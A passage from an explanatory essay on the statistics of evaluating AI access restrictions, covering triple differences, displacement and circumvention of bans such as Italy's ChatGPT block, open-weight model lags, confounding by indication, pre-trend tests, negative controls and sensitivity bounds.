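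They then simulated how this affects precision. They estimated each policy's effect on an invented outcome while controlling for all the others, and repeated the exercise after shuffling every policy at random across places and dates. The variance was typically 57 times as large with the real pattern of adoption as with the shuffled one. The width of a confidence interval grows with the square root of the variance, so the interval would be about 7.5 times as wide. For an estimate of −8, an interval from −10 to −6 would widen to about −23 to +7.

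The factor of 57 assumes that every policy in a database affects the outcome, so it would be smaller for a researcher who needs to control for only two or three. But each database covers a single field and leaves out laws from other fields, recessions and changes in enforcement. The clustering also varied widely. The median correlation was 0.65 among American states' rules on cannabis and 0.04 among countries' laws on gay and transgender rights. National policies appeared to cluster less than state ones in this sample, which is mildly encouraging for comparing countries' limits on AI.

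Matthay and colleagues describe the clustering of policies as a failure of overlap. If places with policy A always have policy B, no place with A alone is available for comparison. They recommend testing for this before a study begins. An analyst can list every concurrent change by unit and date and try to predict the restriction from that list. If the prediction is nearly perfect, the study will not be able to isolate the restriction's effect.

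### Using exempt users to measure the other change

A restriction often covers only some of the users where it applies. If a concurrent change affects everybody there, researchers can measure its effect on the exempt users. Economists call this method triple differences. Suppose a developer restricts a model for unverified accounts in some regions but exempts verified ones, while police in the same regions run a campaign that affects both. The numbers in this example are invented changes in misuse incidents per 1,000 accounts.

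| | Regions with the restriction | Other regions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified accounts | −3 | +10 | −13 |
| Verified accounts | −1 | +4 | −5 |
| Difference | | | −8 |

The −13 contains both the restriction and the campaign. The −5 contains only the campaign, and subtracting it leaves −8 for the restriction.

Olden and Møen (2022) show in *The Triple Difference Estimator* that the triple-difference estimate can be unbiased even if both difference-in-differences estimates are biased, as long as the bias is the same in each. Verified and unverified accounts can follow different trends, and so can the two sets of regions. The analyst only has to assume that, without the restriction, the gap between the two kinds of account would have changed by the same amount in both sets of regions.

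That assumption fails if police concentrate on unverified accounts. The method also fails if the restriction affects the users it exempts. If people who lose access borrow verified accounts and add 1 incident per 1,000 there, the second row's difference becomes −4 and the estimate becomes −9, which exaggerates the restriction's benefit.

Weighting is also harder with three differences than with two. Suppose the campaign prevents 6 incidents per 1,000 accounts in high-crime regions and 2 in low-crime ones. If three-quarters of the unverified accounts in the restricted regions are in high-crime areas, but only a quarter of the verified accounts are, the campaign lowers misuse by 5 among the unverified accounts and by 3 among the verified ones. An analyst who weights the comparisons for unverified and verified accounts separately, then subtracts, gets −13 − (−3) = −10. *Better Understanding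 Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) traces this error to averaging the two comparisons over different mixes of accounts. The paper's solution is to weight all three comparison groups to resemble the restricted accounts, which here changes the verified accounts' −3 to −5 and gives the correct answer of −8.

Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna also warn against pooling all the units not yet treated into one comparison group, although doing so is harmless in ordinary staggered designs. The share of accounts that a restriction would cover may differ between cohorts, in which case the cohorts' different trends no longer cancel out. They instead compare with one not-yet-treated cohort at a time and combine the results. When they used their estimator to study emissions trading in China, they found a modest effect on the share of low-carbon patents that was not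 statistically significant, whereas the usual regression had given a significant one.

### Estimating the whole bundle

If two changes always came together, an analyst can still estimate their joint effect. In the 16 regions, −13 is the correct estimate of the combined effect of the restriction and the police campaign. Matthay, Gottlieb and colleagues, in *Analytic methods for estimating the health effects of social policies*, list estimating the joint effect among eight ways of handling clustered policies, and note that lawmakers may want this estimate if they would adopt the measures together anyway.

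Most of the other approaches on their list also change the research question. A researcher can drop places where the other policy varied, or study an outcome that only one of the policies should affect. Replacing a yes-or-no variable with a measure of degree, such as the size of a tax, sometimes helps. For an AI model, that could be the share of requests a filter refuses, if the developer set the filter differently in different places. Of the 55 policy studies that Matthay and colleagues reviewed, only 17 reported checking for clustered policies.

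Researchers have handled Florida's campaign against "pill mills", clinics that freely prescribed opioids, in two ways. *Regulating quasi-legal markets*, a study of state laws on pain clinics, notes that Florida combined its law with other policies and enforcement, and repeats the analysis without Florida. A study by Chang and colleagues, described in the review by Matthay and colleagues, kept Florida and compared it with Georgia to estimate the joint effect of its clinic law and its prescription monitoring programme. Excluding Florida gives a cleaner estimate for the other states but none for Florida. The joint estimate covers Florida, but another state could not use it to decide which of the two measures to copy.

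If two changes affect misuse in the same direction, a joint estimate limits how large each effect can be. For example, if neither the restriction nor the police campaign can increase fraud, the restriction's effect in the 16 regions is between 0 and −13. The joint estimate sets no such limits if one change lowers misuse and the other raises it.

### A new law and a closed website

The deepfake study by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro has this difficulty. When the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, President Trump had already indicated he would sign it. MrDeepfakes shut down a week later, saying a critical service provider had cut it off. Nobody has confirmed that the vote led to the shutdown. The vote and the shutdown could both affect all three forums in the study, so the researchers treated them as one compound intervention that began with the vote.

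Other things were happening that spring. A dated log is the easiest way to avoid overlooking them, and the study contains enough detail to compile one.

| Date in 2025 | Event | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Deadline for websites to assess their illegal content under the UK's Online Safety Act | All three forums, including their other pornography |
| 14–25 April | 4chan goes offline after an incident | Every board on 4chan |
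| 23 April | CivitAI, a platform for AI-generated images, adjusts its content policies | People who make deepfakes, on any forum |
| 28 April | The House passes the Take It Down Act | Sexual deepfakes on all three forums |
| 5 May | MrDeepfakes closes | Sexual deepfakes on all three forums |
| 19 May | The Act becomes law | Sexual deepfakes on all three forums |

Researchers can use a log like this to tell which events the comparison accounts for. Each synthetic control came from the same site as its deepfake section, so the effects of an event that affected a whole site equally should cancel out. The effects of the 4chan outage may cancel out, although people who request deepfakes could have returned sooner than everyone else. The effects of CivitAI's change would not, because it concerned AI-generated images and probably mattered little to people who post other pornography. The log can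 also miss events, since police operations are often secret and developers can alter filters without telling anyone.

The data run from November 2024 to September 2025, with 23 weeks after the vote. The gaps below are weekly averages relative to the synthetic controls. A rank of 1 means that, of all the sections tested, the section moved furthest from its synthetic control after the vote, relative to the gap between them before it.

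| Section | What the researchers counted | Gap per week | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forum, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| First forum, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Second forum, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Second forum, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Second forum, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Second forum, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |
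| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

The 4chan board is not only for deepfakes, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts and found that 86% asked for sexual deepfakes. On the second forum, they saw a significant change only under the "AI-generated" tag.

The increase on the first forum began before the vote, so the researchers reran the analysis as if the intervention had started on 16 March, the British deadline. The gap in posts rose slightly, from 737 to 763 a week, and the gap in new contributors fell from 111 to 103. The choice of date therefore does not explain the increase. This check cannot identify the cause, however. Users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one, and the researchers could not tell which law had affected which users.

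Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro state that their design "cannot isolate individual effects", but they argue that the size and persistence of the increases support a causal reading of the events taken together. That seems reasonable for the forums where the synthetic control fitted well. They go further and infer that the law did not deter many users. The closure probably increased posts on the remaining forums, and the law, if it did anything, probably reduced them. An increase of 737 posts a week is equally consistent with the closure adding 737 and the law doing nothing, or with the closure adding 1,000 and the law preventing 263. The study does show that any deterrent effect of the law on these forums was smaller than the combined effect of everything that increased posting.

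Data on where the posters live might have separated the law's effect from that of MrDeepfakes' closure, because the Act is an American law and users everywhere lost the site. A triple difference could compare the change in deepfake posts, relative to other pornography, between American and foreign users. It would estimate how much more the law affected Americans, if the closure affected both groups equally. But 4chan's users post anonymously, and on the other two forums the researchers counted usernames without trying to identify anyone.

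## When users get round the restriction or move elsewhere

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that posting rose on other deepfake forums when MrDeepfakes closed. If an analyst had used those forums as the comparison group, each post that moved would have added to the closure's estimated effect twice, once by lowering the count at MrDeepfakes and again by raising the count expected there without the closure.

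The formulas so far give each unit only two possible outcomes, Y¹ with the restriction and Y⁰ without it. This is valid if restricted units actually lose access and if restricting one unit doesn't affect misuse by any other, a condition statisticians call "no interference". Without that second condition, a region's misuse can depend on which other regions are restricted, and 16 regions have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible combinations of restricted and unrestricted regions.

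Users of AI models can break both conditions. Some get round the restriction (circumvention), and some take their misuse to a place or service the restriction doesn't cover (displacement). Displacement is one kind of spillover, which is any effect of the restriction on units it doesn't cover.

### Errors in opposite directions

Suppose a restriction would prevent 10 incidents per 100,000 people if everyone lost access, but 40% of the restricted users keep it. The estimate is then

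(1 − 0.4) × (−10) = −6

A developer judging its own block needs the −6, because that is what the block achieved, but this figure understates the effect of losing access. Dividing by 0.6 gives −10 again only if the people who keep access are typical. They probably aren't, since those with the most to gain from misuse will try hardest to get round the block. If the 40% who keep access were responsible for 90% of the misuse that depends on the model, the estimate would be −1, and dividing by 0.6 would give only −1.7.

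Displacement makes the estimate too large. Let a be the fall in the restricted regions, s the share of it that moves to the comparison regions, and r the restricted population divided by the comparison population. Then

estimate = −a × (1 + s × r)

net change = −a × (1 − s)

If misuse falls by 10 and 6 of that moves to equally large comparison regions, the estimate is −10 − 6 = −16, while the net change is −4. An analyst who sees only the −16 cannot work backwards, because other combinations produce it too:

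| Share that moves | Restricted regions | Comparison regions | Estimate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16 | 0 | −16 | −16 |
| 25% | −12.8 | +3.2 | −16 | −9.6 |
| 60% | −10 | +6 | −16 | −4 |
| All | −8 | +8 | −16 | 0 |

A larger comparison group brings the estimate closer to the change in the restricted regions, but not to the net change. If the group has ten times the population of those regions, the displaced misuse raises its rate by just 0.6, and the estimate is −10.6. The change in the restricted regions is −10, while the net change is still −4.

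Propensity-score weighting can make the error worse, because displaced users may well go to the places most like the ones they left. In the 16 regions, two high-crime comparison regions carry three-quarters of the weight. If the restriction pushes 8 extra reports per 100,000 people into each of those two, the weighted comparison change rises from 25 to 31 and the estimate goes from −8 to −14. Without weights, the same displacement would raise the comparison average by only 2.

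### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023 and lifted the ban four weeks later. Three studies used the ban and public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to estimate how ChatGPT affected programmers' ordinary work. They did not measure misuse, but they show how hard it is to interpret the effects of a ban that people can get round.

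Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. On the first working day, Italian searches about virtual private networks rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of one part of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky inferred that programmers lost time looking for ways round the ban but soon found them.

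The 50% figure is an uncertain estimate of the fall in the chance that a user published a software release on a given day. That chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4%. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and three broader measures of activity showed no clear change. Italy had nearly 1,000 such users in the data, so the estimate amounts to about 23 fewer releases. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 10% fall to a 90% fall.

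Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced this analysis with one of over 36,000 users and found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced users in Italy became slightly more productive. Their chance of producing any output on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points from about 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. One possible reason is that less experienced users had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. Experienced users seem to have resolved fewer reported problems.

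Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, analysed 88,022 users over 16 weeks. They used propensity scores to match Italian users with people abroad with similar profiles, earlier activity and programming languages. Productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban, and by 15.2% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky had found a gain for beginners.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
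|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period of the main result | First 2 business days | First 4 business days | All 4 weeks |
| Outcome | Any release that day | Any output that day | Number of contributions that week |
| "Less experienced" | No single definition | Account from 2017 or later | Newest quarter of accounts |
| Result | About −50% | No overall change | −6.4% |

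These choices could explain much of the disagreement. A yes-or-no measure of daily output doesn't detect a programmer's drop from ten code changes a day to eight, but a weekly count does. Four days may also be too short for the loss of a tool to slow a project. Chance probably also plays a part. In the weekly estimates by Bonabi and colleagues, productivity was 7.9% lower in the first week of the ban and 7.4% lower in the fourth, but only 2.9% and 0.7% lower in the weeks between. Neither steady dependence on ChatGPT nor gradual circumvention would produce that pattern.

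The studies also make conflicting assumptions about how much access Italians lost. Bonabi and colleagues repeated their analysis for the first week alone, when they thought few people would have got round the ban, and were reassured by the similar result. But searches for ways round the ban had peaked on the first working day. Bonabi and colleagues also state that no rival general-purpose chatbot was available in these countries, and date the European launches of Google's Bard to July 2023 and Anthropic's Claude to May 2024. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that both chatbots were accessible during the ban.

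GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant, remained available. To test whether people had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supports with projects in other languages. Productivity fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. They considered these results similar and concluded that few people had switched. The difference is estimated too imprecisely to be sure, but a smaller fall in the first group is what one would expect if some people had switched.

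If people switched to another product or got round the ban, all three studies measured the effect of an imperfect block on one product, which is probably a smaller change than losing AI help altogether. A study of misuse would have the same problem, and its users would have stronger reasons to evade the block and hide that they had done so. The analyst therefore needs separate evidence on how many restricted users kept access.

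### Misuse that moves between services

In 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned deepfake models of real people, which are small add-on files that make an image generator reproduce a particular person. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) had counted 33,804 of them on the site in January of that year. The paper cites a journalist's report that about 5,000 deepfake models moved to Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models, after the ban.

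If the ban removed all 33,804 models from Civitai, the number available across the two sites fell by about 28,800, or 85%. An analyst who used Hugging Face as the comparison would have estimated a fall of 38,800, by adding Hugging Face's gain of about 5,000 models to Civitai's loss. Even the 85% is probably too high, because models could also move to other sites and private channels. The figure doesn't measure the fall in abuse either, since anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep making images with it.

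Restrictions can also displace legitimate work. Project Glasswing gave software companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, but did not give it to the outside researchers who search those companies' code for flaws and are paid for each valid report. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. They were as likely to be active as before. Part of the 57% drop may continue a decline that began before the launch.

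Any study that uses those other vendors as a comparison group would understate how much the programme increased disclosures by the firms that had access, because the programme also increased the number of reports those vendors received.

### Open models set a time limit

Displacement becomes easier when people can download a model as capable as the restricted one. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in early December that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, put it at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in 2025, according to Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

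These lags limit how long a restriction can keep a capability from determined users. If an equivalent open model appears six months into a year-long restriction and everyone who wants it can use it immediately, an effect of −10 a month averages −5 a month over the year. A restriction can work for longer when the model is well ahead of the public ones. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on a test of writing working exploits for software flaws, while another US developer's strongest public model scored 40.7 and the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4.

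In practice, people find substitutes at different times. Commey models this with a constant rate λ, so that the share of users still without a substitute after t years is

e^(−λt)

If the average wait is six months, λ is 2 per year, and about 37% of users still lack a substitute after six months and 14% after a year. If the restriction's effect shrinks in proportion, an initial effect of −10 a month averages −10 × (1 − e⁻²) / 2 ≈ −4.3 a month over the first year. A study of only the first two months would find an effect of about −8.5 a month, and applying that estimate to the whole year would overstate the restriction's effect.

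The rate also depends on who the users are. A state agency may be able to steal a model or buy access through an intermediary, while a casual abuser may never find a substitute. Users who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. The developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model released in July 2026, recommends at least 64 specialised chips. A restriction may therefore keep deterring casual misuse long after it stops delaying the most capable attackers.

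Restrictions delay defenders too. Commey shows that if attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restricting both gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders get. Whether the restriction does more harm than good then depends partly on how much casual misuse it prevents. Commey's rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured how long either group takes to find substitutes.

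### When protection spreads

A staged release that starts with defenders is meant to have spillovers. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. Early access gives the bank time to remove flaws before an attack can begin, and how well the bank uses that time depends on how much of the harm it would have to pay for. But the prospect of repairs also makes the attacker hurry, so a study that stopped soon after general release might count attacks that would otherwise have come later.

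Gans's model has one bank, but many organisations run the same software. When a company fixes a flaw in its operating system or browser, every customer who installs the update is safer, including those outside the programme. The Glasswing partners could also use Mythos Preview on open-source software, which anyone may copy and use. In Mosk's data, the teams that maintain versions of Linux had no access to Mythos Preview, yet they passed on fixes for flaws in Glasswing firms' software in a median of one day.

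When early access also protects the comparison firms, this spillover makes difference-in-differences understate the total benefit. Suppose early access prevents 10 successful attacks on partner firms and 4 on an equal number of similar firms that run the same software. If those similar firms are the comparison group, the estimate is −10 − (−4) = −6, or 6 attacks prevented, although the programme prevented 14. An analyst who saw little difference between the two groups might wrongly conclude that early access had achieved little.

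Whether there is much protection to spread depends on how quickly defenders work. In Commey's model, they repair at rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the public gets the model after τ years. The chance that a typical defender finishes before both of those events is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start works only 11% of the time. With Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 and 0.95 per year, it works 70% of the time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) adds that defenders have to build and test a patch, while attackers only have to write an exploit for the flaw. If both sides get the same model on the same day, attackers therefore speed up more, which is an argument for giving defenders access first.

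### Designs that allow for spillover

One response is to use units large enough to contain most of the movement. In the example where 6 of the 10 incidents move, suppose 5 of those 6 go to neighbouring regions. If the analyst merges each restricted region with those neighbours, incidents change by −10 + 5 = −5 in total in the merged units and by +1 in the equally large comparison units. The estimate is then −6, much closer to the net change of −4 than the earlier estimate of −16. Merging leaves fewer units to analyse, and it may not help at all with online misuse, since a user in one country can switch to a service run from another.

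Analysts can also choose comparison units that are unlikely to receive spillovers. Chinese software firms suit Mosk's study because Anthropic bars them from its models and the displaced researchers had reported almost no flaws in the firms' code before the launch. Some researchers did turn to Chinese code afterwards, but Mosk's estimate of that shift is based on few people. However, units isolated from the restricted ones tend to differ from them in other ways. Chinese firms are smaller and follow different disclosure rules, so the parallel-trends assumption is harder to defend.

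Exposure mapping keeps the affected units in the study and measures how strongly the restriction elsewhere could reach them. The analyst replaces the 65,536 combinations with two numbers for each unit: D, which is 1 if the unit is itself restricted, and E, its exposure to restrictions elsewhere. In the simplest version,

change in misuse = common change + b × D + c × E

where b is the effect of a unit's own restriction and c is the spillover. Suppose that half of the comparison regions share a language and fraud networks with the restricted ones (E = 1) and the other half do not (E = 0), while E is 0 for the restricted regions themselves. Misuse rises by 12 in the first half and stays level in the second. The average rise of 6 produced the misleading −16. Treating the two halves separately gives b = −10 and c = +12, and with equal populations the net change is −10 + ½ × 12 = −4.

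This works only if the exposure measure is right. If some misuse also moved to the supposedly unexposed regions, both b and c would be wrong. Mosk measured each researcher's exposure as the share of their 2024 discoveries in Glasswing firms' code. Those data end more than a year before the launch, which limits regression to the mean. But exposure came from the code of a limited number of vendors, so the 7,237 researchers provide far fewer than 7,237 independent comparisons.

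For a legislator, the most direct approach is to use total misuse as the outcome, counting incidents in every region and with every tool, including those displaced by the restriction. But the analyst can then no longer subtract the comparison regions, because they are part of the total. The counterfactual needs another source, such as a forecast from earlier years or a type of crime that AI does little to help. Either choice brings back the problem of concurrent changes, such as a nationwide police operation in the same month.

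## Hidden confounding, few units and rare incidents

Police operations usually become public eventually, so an analyst can log them, but a developer's reasons for choosing whom to restrict may never become public. Its staff may have seen accounts in one country testing scam scripts, or received a warning from an intelligence agency. A propensity score built from crime rates and user numbers will not include that information. Epidemiologists call the resulting error confounding by indication, because the reason for giving a treatment also predicts the outcome.

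Spironolactone, a drug for heart failure, cut the death rate by about 30% in a randomised trial. Freemantle, Marston and colleagues, in *Making inferences on treatment effects from real world data*, tried to reproduce that result from general-practice records by matching patients who took the drug with very similar patients who did not. In the matched groups, the patients on the drug died more often, and the estimate was 6.4 standard errors away from the trial's. About 80% of the treated patients survived the first year in both studies, so the discrepancy probably came from the comparison group. Doctors seem to have given the drug to patients who looked sicker in ways the records did not capture.

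Developers who restrict whatever they expect to be misused create the same bias, which makes a restriction look less useful than it is. In the 16-region example, weighting gave the correct estimate of 17 − 25 = −8. If the developer also knew that fraud gangs in the restricted regions were about to expand, and the expansion added 5 reports per 100,000 people, the average change there would be +22 and the estimate would be 22 − 25 = −3.

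Differencing would have removed those 5 reports if the gangs had been adding them all along. The analyst therefore needs to know whether the developer's private evidence showed that misuse was already steadily high or that it was about to rise. If the evidence showed a temporary spike instead, regression to the mean would bias the estimate in the opposite direction from a coming rise.

The best remedy is to obtain the private evidence. In *Using imputed pre-treatment cholesterol in a propensity score model*, a study of heart disease, ordinary propensity weighting understated the benefit of statins because some patients were already taking them when the study began. Nobody had recorded these patients' cholesterol before treatment, although high cholesterol was a main reason for prescribing statins. Once the researchers estimated the missing values and included them in the propensity score,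 the results agreed with the wider literature. A developer's own risk rating for each country or account, made before the release decision, could serve the same purpose.

Without that evidence, the analyst can at least compare estimates across bands of the propensity score. Freemantle and colleagues found the most misleading results among patients whose scores were low, meaning they were unlikely to get the drug. A doctor who prescribed it anyway probably had a reason that the score missed. Estimates from the two low-crime regions that the developer restricted are suspect for the same reason, although a restriction's true effect may also differ between regions.

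### Testing earlier trends

The usual check is whether the two groups followed similar trends before the restriction. Wang and colleagues describe the convention of reading small, statistically insignificant differences as support for parallel trends. Of the 42 medical studies that Feng and colleagues reviewed, 28 ran a test of this kind, and none calculated how likely the test was to detect a real difference.

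Tests for diverging trends before treatment are often not very likely to detect a divergence. Roth, in *Pre-test with Caution*, examined 12 published economics papers and calculated how steep a steady divergence each paper's test would catch half the time. In the worst case, a divergence that steep would bias the result by more than the paper's estimated effect, and the 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect only 24% of the time.

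In the simplest case, the restriction has no effect, and there is one period before it and one after, both measured with equal precision relative to the same baseline. A steady divergence shifts the two estimates by the same amount in opposite directions. If the test misses the divergence half the time, the later estimate will wrongly show a significant effect half the time, instead of the intended 5%.

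Passing the test can make the bias worse. Suppose the gap between restricted and comparison forums is growing by 10 posts a month, from 40 in February to 50 in March and 60 in April, and a restriction with no effect starts in April. If the March gap is 42 by chance, the earlier rise is only 2 posts, so the analyst goes ahead. But the rise from March to April, which is all bias, is then 18 posts instead of 10. In the papers Roth examined, going ahead only when the test is passed could roughly double the bias in the first period.

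Adding earlier months of data helps if the divergence is steady, but much less if its cause is recent. Roth gives the example of a study of COVID-19 cases, for which trends before 2019 would be uninformative. Phishing trends in 2023 are a similarly poor guide to misuse of a capability that first appeared in 2026.

Feng and colleagues suggest a non-inferiority test, in which the analyst sets the largest tolerable divergence and proceeds only if the data rule out anything larger. Suppose that maximum is 3 reports a month and the estimated divergence is 1, with a standard error of 2. The study would pass a conventional test because the estimate is not statistically significant, but it would fail the non-inferiority test because the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is 1 + 1.645 × 2 ≈ 4.3, which is above 3.

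Using a placebo date is a variant of the same check. The analyst pretends that the restriction began earlier, as the Change.org researchers did with October 2022, and looks for an effect before there could be one. This can expose a divergence that was already under way. The test has the same trouble with noisy data, and it cannot detect anything that began on the real date, such as a rival's release or the gangs' expansion.

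### Outcomes that the restriction cannot affect

A negative-control outcome, which the restriction cannot change but the suspected source of bias would, does cover the right dates. If the outcome of interest is phishing, the control might be card skimming, because criminals who copy bank cards at cash machines have no use for a chatbot. In the earlier example of a police campaign in all the restricted regions, the estimate for phishing was −13. If the same method gave −5 for skimming, the analyst would know that something besides the restriction was reducing fraud. Subtracting the −5 would give the correct −8 if the campaign reduced both crimes equally.

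Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, set out two conditions, that the restriction must not affect the control and that the control must share the sources of bias. A crime that needs no AI is more likely to meet the first condition but less likely to meet the second, because a developer's private evidence probably concerns people who are about to misuse AI, and their plans would not affect that crime. Skimming rates would reveal a police campaign against fraud in general, but would not change while gangs prepared their chatbots. The first condition can also fail if fraudsters who lose the chatbot take up skimming.

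A reassuring result is therefore weak evidence. It may mean that there is no bias, that skimming is too rare to show one, or that two biases cancel. An alarming result is also ambiguous. *Negative controls*, a paper on their limitations, points out that measurement error in the control can produce one. A campaign that encourages victims to report fraud could also produce one. Researchers seldom discuss these problems. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias.

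With dozens of controls, an analyst can try to measure the typical bias. Suppose that 40 outcomes which the restriction cannot affect show an average "effect" of −2, with a standard deviation of 3 beyond sampling error. An estimate of −8 with a standard error of 2 would normally be 4 standard errors from zero. Calibrated against the controls, it is only

(−8 + 2) / √(3² + 2²) ≈ −1.7

standard errors from what bias alone would produce, and the p-value rises from under 0.001 to about 0.10. Bots and colleagues caution that this works only if the controls represent the biases in the estimate of interest. Few studies of AI misuse will have 40 suitable outcomes anyway.

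### How strong must the hidden factor be?

Some methods leave the hidden factor unidentified and ask how large it would have to be to overturn the result. The E-value does this for ratios. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula, in which RR is the ratio of the risk with the restriction to the risk without it:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse. If a restriction seems to cut misuse by 20%, RR is 0.8, its inverse is 1.25, and E = 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25) ≈ 1.81. To explain away the whole reduction, a hidden factor would need a risk ratio of at least about 1.8 with both the restriction and misuse, after adjusting for the measured characteristics. If one of those associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

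*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends also reporting the E-value for the confidence limit. If the interval reached 0.95, that E-value would be only about 1.3. The guidelines also recommend comparing E-values with the associations of measured factors. In the example, high-crime regions were three times as likely as low-crime ones to face the restriction, so a hidden factor that made the restriction 1.8 times as likely would not be surprising.

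The E-value suits this problem poorly. Its formula is for comparing risks, but here a hidden factor matters only if it is linked to changes in misuse. The E-value also tests whether a hidden factor could have created an apparent benefit. When developers restrict a release because of private warnings, a hidden factor is more likely to have concealed a real benefit than to have created a false one.

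### Bounds based on earlier departures

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, work directly with differences in trends. They replace the assumption that the groups would have stayed parallel with a limit on how far they could have diverged:

change in the gap between consecutive periods after the start ≤ M × largest such change before it

Both changes are in absolute value, and the gap after the start is the gap that would have existed without the restriction. M = 0 is the ordinary parallel-trends assumption. M = 1 allows departures from parallel trends as large as the largest one observed before the start, which Rambachan and Roth consider a natural benchmark when there are similar numbers of periods before and after.

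Suppose the estimated effect is −8 reports in each of the first three months, and the largest earlier departure was 3 reports from one month to the next. In the first month, the true effect lies within 3M of −8, so its sign is certain as long as M is below 8/3 (about 2.7). Departures can accumulate, so in later months the sign is certain only for smaller values of M.

| Month of the restriction | Range of effects if M = 1 | Value of M at which the range reaches zero |
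|---|---|---|
| First | −11 to −5 | 2.7 |
| Second | −14 to −2 | 1.3 |
| Third | −17 to +1 | 0.9 |

These ranges ignore sampling error. If the estimate of −8 has a standard error of 2, allowing for the usual margin of 1.96 standard errors lowers the first month's breaking point from 2.7 to about 1.4. The 3 is also an estimate, and Rambachan and Roth's confidence intervals account for its sampling error too.

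Knowledge of the setting can narrow the range. If the gap had been growing by a steady 3 a month, another rise of 3 would be more plausible than a fall of 3. Rambachan and Roth's smoothness version continues the earlier trend and limits how much its slope can change. With a limit of 1, the first month's effect is between −12 and −10. An analyst can also restrict the direction of the bias. If the developer acted on warnings of rising misuse, the hidden departure from parallel trends should be upwards. With M = 1, the effect is then between −11 and −8, so −8 would, if anything, understate the benefit. This is a strong assumption, and the analyst would first need to rule out a temporary spike in misuse.

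Real results can be much more fragile than the invented one. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Google's AI search and Reddit, used these bounds. The estimated effect on daily comments stopped being statistically significant once M exceeded 0.3, and the effect on the number of people commenting once M exceeded 0.5. Departures just over half as large as the worst earlier one would therefore leave both results in doubt. None of the 42 medical studies in Feng and colleagues' review used a bounding method.

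The result also depends on which earlier periods the analyst uses. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) lets the analyst weight some periods more heavily, which would suit AI misuse, where last month is usually a better guide than last year. A rush before an announced block can also be mistaken for a large departure from parallel trends. In the earlier example, abusive posts jumped by 30 in the month before the block. Counting that jump as the largest departure would turn an estimate of −40 into a range from −70 to −10 at M = 1. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* sets separate limits for anticipation and for departures from parallel trends.

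M cannot be calculated. If the developer restricted a model because it could do something new, the hidden rise in misuse might be many times larger than any earlier departure. Small earlier departures would then make the bounds look tight when they are least reliable.

### Ten countries, one of them blocked

Apart from the biases discussed so far, an estimate can also be wrong by chance, and the standard way of measuring chance error is unreliable when a study has few units.

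Misuse in one country this month resembles misuse there last month, so analysts usually treat all observations from a country as one cluster and calculate standard errors from how much the clusters vary. Feng and colleagues say this requires about 25 or 30 clusters in each group. With fewer, the standard errors and p-values tend to be too small. With a single restricted country, the regression fits that country's average change exactly, which leaves no residual variation for estimating how much it might have changed by chance.

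One remedy is the wild cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly multiplies each cluster's unexplained variation by a random number and re-estimates the effect. In simulations it can work with about five clusters, but it may miss real effects if only a small share of the clusters are restricted.

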